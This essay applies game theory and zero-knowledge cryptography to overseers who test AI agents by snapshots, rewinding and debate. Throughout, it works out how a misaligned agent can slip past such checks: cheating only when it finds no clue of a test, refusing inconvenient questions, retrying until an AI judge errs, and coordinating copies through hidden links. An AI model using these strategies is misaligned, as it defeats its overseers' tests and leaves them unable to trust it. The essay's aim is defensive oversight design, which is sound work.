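Game theorists call a related condition *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something it once knew, such as whether it has already faced a decision. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrated it in 1997 with an absent-minded driver who passes two identical motorway exits on his way home. Taking the first is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is because he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

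If he could tell the exits apart, he would take the second and get 4. As it is, he has to follow the same rule at both. Always taking the exit gives him 0 and always driving on gives him 1. If he drives on with probability *p*, his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>2</sup> = 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The same payoffs can describe an agent that faces a test and then a real task. If it cheats in the test, the overseer discards it and it gets 0. If it passes the test, it gets 4 for cheating in the real task and 1 for behaving well. An agent that can recognise the test will behave well in it and then always cheat in the real task. If the agent can't tell the two apart, it does best by cheating with probability 1/3 in each. The overseer then catches it in the test in a third of runs, and it cheats in the real task in only 22% of runs.

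The agent gains nothing by reconsidering its rule when a task arrives. It always reaches the test and reaches the real task two times in three, so three out of five tasks it meets are tests. If it expects to follow its rule on any other task, cheating now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Behaving well is worth 2 in the test and 1 in the real task, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study this kind of testing for an overseer who can only run simulated tasks and hide which task is real, and cannot restrict what a possibly misaligned system does or punish it. They find that in this setting a test can both expose a misaligned system and discourage it from misbehaving.

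With the payoffs above, adding more tests discourages cheating further. If the agent must pass two tests before the real task, it does best by cheating one time in nine, so it passes both tests and then cheats in the real task only about 9% of the time. With three tests, its best choice is never to cheat. Snapshots make the tests easy to repeat because each copy starts with no memory of the others.

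But the benefit depends on hiding every clue that the agent is being tested. Suppose nine out of ten copies notice a closed connection, which never happens in the real task. The agent can behave well when it sees this clue and cheat otherwise. It then passes a single test 90% of the time and always cheats in the real task. Even with three tests, it passes all three 73% of the time.

An agent that suspects a test just as often during real work as during tests can't tell the two apart, so suspicion alone doesn't give it this advantage. An overseer who measures how often the agent suspects a test during tests also needs to know how often it suspects one during real work.

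The overseer can help remove clues that an agent is a copy by making the live agent's situation more like a copy's. It can restore the live agent from a snapshot before each turn too, so that its connections close just as often, and send it some questions in the examiner's wording. Under the 2019 debate rules, the other side can quote any copy's answer to the judge, so a debater that recognises it is a copy still has a reason to answer as if the debate depended on its answer.

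## Attacks described in the theory of rewinding

Even a copy that doesn't know it is a copy can make rewinding slow or misleading. Cryptographers discovered several ways this can happen while studying *zero-knowledge* protocols, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. To prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge, they write a *simulator*, a program that produces a realistic conversation without the prover's secret. The verifier could have run the simulator itself, so the real conversation gives it no new information.

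A simulator can work without the secret because it can rewind the verifier, which may not cooperate. An overseer who rewinds an agent is in much the same position.

### Refusing some questions

*How To Construct Constant-Round Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for NP* (Goldreich and Kahan, 1996) uses a puzzle about colouring a network, which is easiest to picture as a map. The prover claims to have coloured the map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. It shuffles the colours and commits to each country's colour. The verifier then picks a border, and the prover reveals the colours of the two countries on either side.

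If the colouring is impossible, at least one border must be wrong. On a map with 20 countries and 40 borders, a cheating prover could pass a single test 39 times in 40. Goldreich and Kahan therefore run 1,600 tests at once for a map of this size, each with freshly shuffled colours, so a cheating prover has less than one chance in 400 million of passing them all.

The simulator has no valid colouring. If it knew which borders the verifier was going to pick, it could simply give those pairs of countries different colours. The protocol makes this possible by having the verifier commit to all 1,600 borders at the start:

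1. The simulator commits to meaningless colours, and the verifier opens its list of borders.
2. The simulator rewinds the verifier to just after the verifier's own commitment, and this time commits to colours that differ across every border on the list.
3. The verifier opens its list again. The commitment is binding, so the list is the same, and the simulator can finish the conversation.

A dishonest verifier can refuse to open its list. If it refuses in step 1, the simulator stops, because an honest prover would stop too. But if the verifier opens the list in step 1 and refuses in step 3, the simulator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the verifier opens the list again. Suppose the verifier opens its list one time in three. The simulator gets past step 1 in a third of conversations and then needs three tries on average, so it averages one try per conversation.

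In general, the average number of tries is *q*/*p*, where *q* is the chance that the verifier opens its list after seeing meaningless colours and *p* is the chance that it does so after seeing prepared ones. The verifier can't see the colours, so *p* and *q* must be almost equal, but two tiny numbers can be almost equal and still have an enormous ratio. If *q* is 2<sup>−50</sup> and *p* is 2<sup>−100</sup>, no practical test could tell them apart, but the simulator would need about a million billion tries on average.

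Goldreich and Kahan solve this by having the simulator estimate *q*. Once the verifier has opened its list, the simulator repeats step 1 until it has seen a fixed number of openings, say 100, and calculates the estimate from the number of runs this took. It then limits its tries in step 3 to a number proportional to 1/*q*. If the verifier opens its list 1% of the time, the estimate takes about 10,000 runs, but the simulator needs it in only 1% of conversations, so the average is about 100 runs per conversation.

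An overseer can do the same with an agent that often declines to answer. The overseer can measure how often copies answer a question, use that rate to limit the number of copies, and record a refusal if it reaches the limit.

The overseer also has to decide how refusals affect the verdict. Rosen (2003) notes in *The Round-Complexity of Black-Box Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* that in protocols like Goldreich and Kahan's, a verifier that refuses to reveal even one of its choices ends all the parallel tests, so it can't skip inconvenient tests and continue with the rest.

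Ignoring refusals can make random checks worthless. When Alice had marked 200 papers, 50 of them falsely, Bob caught her about 99% of the time with sixteen random picks. If she declines to discuss any paper she marked falsely, and the rules let Bob pick another instead, he will never catch her. Counting a refusal as a failed check restores his chance to about 99%.

Honest agents sometimes have good reasons to refuse. If an honest Alice can't discuss 1% of her papers, perhaps because she no longer has access to them, a rule that punishes any refusal would make her lose 15% of the time. If the rules allow one failure in sixteen, she loses only about 1% of the time, and Bob still catches the dishonest Alice about 94% of the time. The rules should count refusals and wrong answers together, because otherwise a dishonest agent would choose whichever was penalized less.

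Refusals can also show that a copy has learned something it shouldn't know. Suppose the overseer asks 200 copies a question as soon as it takes the snapshot, and asks 200 more the same question after the debate. If nothing about the debate has reached the later copies, both groups should refuse equally often. If 10 of the early copies refuse and 30 of the later ones do, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The overseer should then look for a leak before relying on any of the later answers.

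### Conversations inside conversations

A server may have to prove claims to many clients at once, and one attacker can control all the clients and choose the order of the messages. *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, by Dwork, Naor and Sahai, showed that protocols that are secure when run one at a time may leak information when their runs overlap.

In their example, as Rosen describes it, the attacker starts *n* sessions of a four-message protocol and finishes them in reverse order, so session 1 starts first and ends last. Its choices in each session depend on every earlier message, and it abandons all the sessions if any one fails.

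To find out what the attacker chose in session 1, the simulator has to get through all the later sessions. It then rewinds to session 1 and changes its own message there. This changes the attacker's choices in every later session, so the simulator has to deal with them all over again. If *W*(*m*) is the work needed for *m* sessions, then

*W*(*m*) ≥ 2 × *W*(*m* − 1)

The work at least doubles with each extra session, so 40 sessions need more than a trillion runs.

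In *A Note on the Round-Complexity of Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, Rosen explains Richardson and Kilian's defence, which adds *k* extra exchanges to the start of each session. The simulator can rewind in any of these exchanges and needs to succeed in only one. If *m* − 1 other sessions start during these exchanges, no more than (*m* − 1)/*k* of them start during at least one exchange. The simulator abandons any attempt in which more sessions than this start, so it never loses much work at once.

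The simulator may still have to rewind within the remaining sessions, and those rewinds may require further rewinds inside them. For 1,000 sessions, this nesting is about ten levels deep with two extra exchanges, but only two levels deep with 32. If each level multiplied the work by 1,000, using 32 extra exchanges instead of two would reduce the total from 10<sup>30</sup> runs to a million.

*Concurrent Zero Knowledge Proofs with Logarithmic Round-Complexity* (Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2002) reduced the number of exchanges to slightly more than the logarithm of the security parameter, which sets the protocol's level of security. Its simulator uses Kilian and Petrank's method, which fixes the rewinding times in advance, whatever order the attacker chooses.

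Rosen's thesis, which includes joint work with Canetti, Kilian and Petrank, shows that simulators of this kind can't work with many fewer exchanges, because the number they need grows at least as fast as log *n*/log log *n*, where *n* is the security parameter. Rosen's earlier note considered only attackers that never refuse to answer, and proved only that at least eight messages are necessary. The stronger result uses attackers that sometimes refuse, depending on what has happened so far.

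Dwork and colleagues' solution assumes that the computers' clocks run at roughly similar speeds. An honest party can then impose delays and time limits that restrict how sessions can overlap, which is enough for a four-message protocol.

Backtracking, the 2019 substitute for snapshots in debates between people, can also make the number of rounds played grow exponentially. If the players have to replay each round once, after finishing all the later rounds and the replays of those rounds, a debate of *m* rounds takes 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> − 2 rounds of play. That is 2,046 for ten rounds and about two million for twenty.

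Questioning snapshots avoids this because the copies answer in separate branches while the main debate continues. Asking ten questions in each of twenty rounds takes only 200 runs. The simulator can't work this way because it has to produce one conversation in which every session succeeds.

The computation required can still grow if the overseer lets debates start other debates. If each copy's answer starts a new debate that questions ten more copies, five levels would need 111,110 copies. If the debaters pursue only one disputed answer at each level, as they did when counting primes, they need 50. The overseer should therefore fix the number of levels and questions in advance. Otherwise, a losing agent could keep raising new disputes until the overseer runs out of computing time.

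### Resetting an honest party

Attackers can also use rewinding against honest parties. An extractor recovered the secret in Schnorr's smart card by resetting the card and sending another challenge, and a thief who controls the card's power supply might be able to do the same. In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (2000), Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali studied attackers who can return an honest prover to its starting state as often as they like. After each reset, the prover reuses the same random numbers.

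In rough terms, their defence for a protocol like Schnorr's has the verifier commit to its challenge before the prover sends anything. The prover then calculates its "random" number from a secret key and the verifier's commitment, using a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

If the attacker resets the prover and sends the same commitment, the prover repeats its first message. But the attacker can open the commitment only to the same challenge, so it gets the same answer and learns nothing. If it sends a new commitment, the prover uses a new number. The attacker therefore never gets the answers to two challenges for the same first message that it would need to calculate the secret.

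Resets also happen by accident. Ristenpart and Yilek showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010) that restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine can make its software repeat random numbers that should be used only once. They found this weakness in widely used web browsers and servers. An attacker could use it to break into encrypted sessions and, in one case, to recover a server's signing key.

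One recommended defense is to combine the random number with the operation's other inputs, such as the secret key and the message to be signed. If the machine repeats a random number but signs a different message, the combined value is still new. If the message is also the same, the machine just produces the same signature again. Schnorr's interactive protocol needs the extra commitment because the card has to choose its number before it sees the challenge.

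Restoring an agent's whole computer also restores its security software, which may then reuse random numbers. If two copies of Alice connect to a server or sign a document, this reuse may expose a key that the real Alice still uses. It is safest to remove such keys from the copies and keep the copies offline. An overseer who saves a seed so that the copies choose the same words should also make sure that their security software draws fresh random numbers.

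Cross-examination can expose an honest agent's secrets even without cryptography. Suppose Alice is willing to reveal only one detail from a patient's record, because several together would identify the patient. She can keep to this limit in a single conversation. But a copy doesn't know what the other copies have revealed, so a dishonest Bob could get ten details from ten copies. The overseer has to track what Alice discloses across all the copies and stop Bob when he reaches the limit.

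Limiting the number of resets can help in cryptography too. *Lower bounds for non-black-box zero knowledge* presents a protocol that, under some unusual assumptions, stays secure if the number of resets is below a bound set in advance.

These defences also work against overseers. An extractor that can only run the card and read its replies has the same abilities as a thief who can reset it, so a defence that stops the thief from learning the card's secret also stops the extractor. If an agent protects its private data this way, the overseer needs another way to examine it, such as reading the saved state.

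### Rewinding the judge

A dishonest prover may want to rewind the verifier. If the verifier's random choices come from a hash of the prover's messages, as in Schnorr signatures, the prover can do this by returning to an earlier point and changing its message to get a new choice.

Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner (2016), in *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, call this a *state restoration attack*. They study proofs with several rounds, in which the verifier can look up parts of each message without reading all of it. Their method of turning such proofs into single messages is safe only if the original proof withstands these attacks.

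Bob's sixteen checks show how much difference a restart can make. The dishonest Alice passes each one with probability 3/4.

| What Alice can do after a failed check | Papers checked, on average, before she passes |
|---|---|
| Undo only the failed check | 21 |
| Start the sixteen checks again | 395 |
| Ask Bob to draw a new set of sixteen papers and check them all | 1,600 |

The sixteen checks protect Bob against a dishonest Alice who has only one attempt. If she can undo one check at a time, she needs only about five extra tries, so the checks hardly slow her down.

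Cryptographers can rule out such attacks by proving that a protocol has *round-by-round soundness*. In such a protocol, a prover who makes a false claim starts in a losing position, and each of the verifier's random choices has only a tiny chance of letting the prover escape, whatever the prover has said. If that chance is at most 2<sup>−80</sup>, a prover who restores the protocol's state 2<sup>60</sup> times has less than one chance in a million of escaping. *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks* (Holmgren, 2019) proves that a protocol has this property exactly when it is secure against state restoration.

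Bob can apply the same idea by drawing all his papers at once and checking more of them. Suppose he wants to keep Alice's chance of success below 1% even if she gets a thousand attempts. Her chance of escaping each draw must then be at most 1 in 100,000, so he needs to draw 41 papers.

A debater that retries until the judge agrees is using a similar attack. A human judge would notice if a debater kept returning with slightly different versions of one argument, but an AI judge starts each debate with no memory of the others, and a developer can run it thousands of times. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of a debater's false arguments and its errors are independent, the debater has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. A developer who shows only the winning debate would make the debater look much more convincing than it is.

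To defend against this attack, the overseer should control all restarts, save every transcript and report how many debates took place before the one it presents. It should also make its random choices only after the debaters have submitted their final arguments. If it allows a hundred attempts, each must be a hundred times less likely to produce an error than if it allowed only one.

Training also gives a debater repeated attempts to persuade the judge. Developers reward the arguments that succeed, so the debater can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without ever restarting a particular debate. Limiting restarts doesn't prevent this, so the overseer also needs to test trained debaters with judges they haven't practised against.

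### Copies that coordinate

Separate copies of a debater can coordinate their answers even if they can't communicate, as Ann and Ben did when they saw the questions for two guessing games at once.

Playing more games still helps the verifier. In a similar game described by Fortnow and colleagues, a quarter of the questions are impossible to win, so the provers' chance of winning *n* games at once is at most (3/4)<sup>n</sup>. Ran Raz later proved that in any game that two separated provers can't always win, their chance of winning all *n* repetitions falls exponentially with *n*. It may fall much more slowly than it would if the games were independent, so an overseer shouldn't multiply the error rates of questions it has asked together.

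Complexity theorists have also studied provers whose answers can be more strongly correlated. In a *no-signalling* strategy, one prover's answers reveal nothing about the other's question, but the two provers' answers can still be correlated in ways that depend on both questions. In another game, Ann and Ben each receive a random bit and must give the same answer unless both bits are 1, in which case their answers must differ. If they can't communicate, they win at most 75% of the time, which they can do by always answering 0.

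Now suppose a hidden program reads both bits and chooses the answers. It gives Ann a random answer, then gives Ben whichever answer wins the game. Ann and Ben always win, but each player's answers, viewed alone, look like a series of coin tosses. Neither player could use these answers to send the other a message.

This difference greatly affects what a verifier can check. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) studies games with two teams of two provers. One team argues that a claim is true and the other that it is false. The verifier asks each prover one question, then decides. This resembles a debate in which the judge questions two copies of each debater.

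If teammates share only answers and random numbers agreed on in advance, the verifier can check at least every claim in NEXP, because it can ignore one team and question the other as two separated provers. Gutoski proved that if both teams can use any no-signalling strategy, the verifier can check exactly the claims in PSPACE. Two-question debates with one prover per side have the same power, so the additional copies add no power in this case.

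An overseer therefore can't confirm that copies are isolated just by checking that each copy's answers stay the same when the questions to the others change. Ann's and Ben's answers would pass that test. The overseer has to look at the answers together and make sure the copies have no connection, such as a shared memory file or a server that handles both requests.

The game can reveal a link between copies. On ordinary computers, isolated copies should win at most about 750 of 1,000 rounds on average, and would reach 800 by luck in fewer than one in 5,000 sets of 1,000 rounds. A score that high would therefore be strong evidence of a link. Scoring lower wouldn't prove that the copies are isolated, because they could have a hidden link and choose not to use it.

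Even isolated copies share any mistake Alice made before the snapshot, so the overseer needs someone who didn't start from the same snapshot to check a fact.

### States that nobody can copy

All these attacks assume that someone can save a party's state and run it again. This is physically impossible for some quantum computers, because nobody can exactly copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a quantum computer's answer can irreversibly change the state that produced it.

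In Kilian's protocol, the extractor needs many answers, possibly millions, from a prover that has committed to a long proof. A classical prover that succeeds with probability ε gives *k* accepted answers in about *k*/ε runs. With a quantum prover, the best earlier method, by Dominique Unruh, succeeds with probability ε<sup>2*k*−1</sup>. If ε is 1/2, the extractor gets two answers one time in eight, but gets twenty only about once in 550 billion attempts.

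In 2021, Chiesa and colleagues found a way to repair the prover instead of copying it. Their extractor records an answer, then makes further measurements on the damaged state until the prover is again almost as likely to succeed as before. The extractor can then ask another question. The repaired state may differ from the original, but this doesn't matter as long as the prover can still give accepted answers.

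The repair works only if recording an answer does limited damage. Chiesa and colleagues therefore require a *collapsing* hash function, which ensures that a prover whose answers are all acceptable can't detect whether anyone has recorded its last answer. Cryptographers can build such functions if learning with errors, a standard problem, is hard for quantum computers.

The new method also works with less successful provers. For a simple protocol with a million possible challenges, Unruh's method guaranteed nothing unless the prover succeeded more than once in a thousand attempts. Chiesa and colleagues' method requires a success rate only slightly above one in a million, the rate a prover could achieve by guessing the challenge.

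Today's language models run on ordinary computers, so an overseer can copy them exactly. But the repair is a useful model for agents that an overseer can restore only approximately, for example because some of their tools run on somebody else's server. A restored agent that performs as well as before may still have a different plan, so its answers are not necessarily good evidence of the original plan. An overseer can check a restored Alice's answers against a plan she wrote down before the snapshot, just as Kilian's extractor can check the repaired prover's answers against the earlier commitment.

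Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that even when an overseer has dealt with all these attacks, a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate's transcript conveys.
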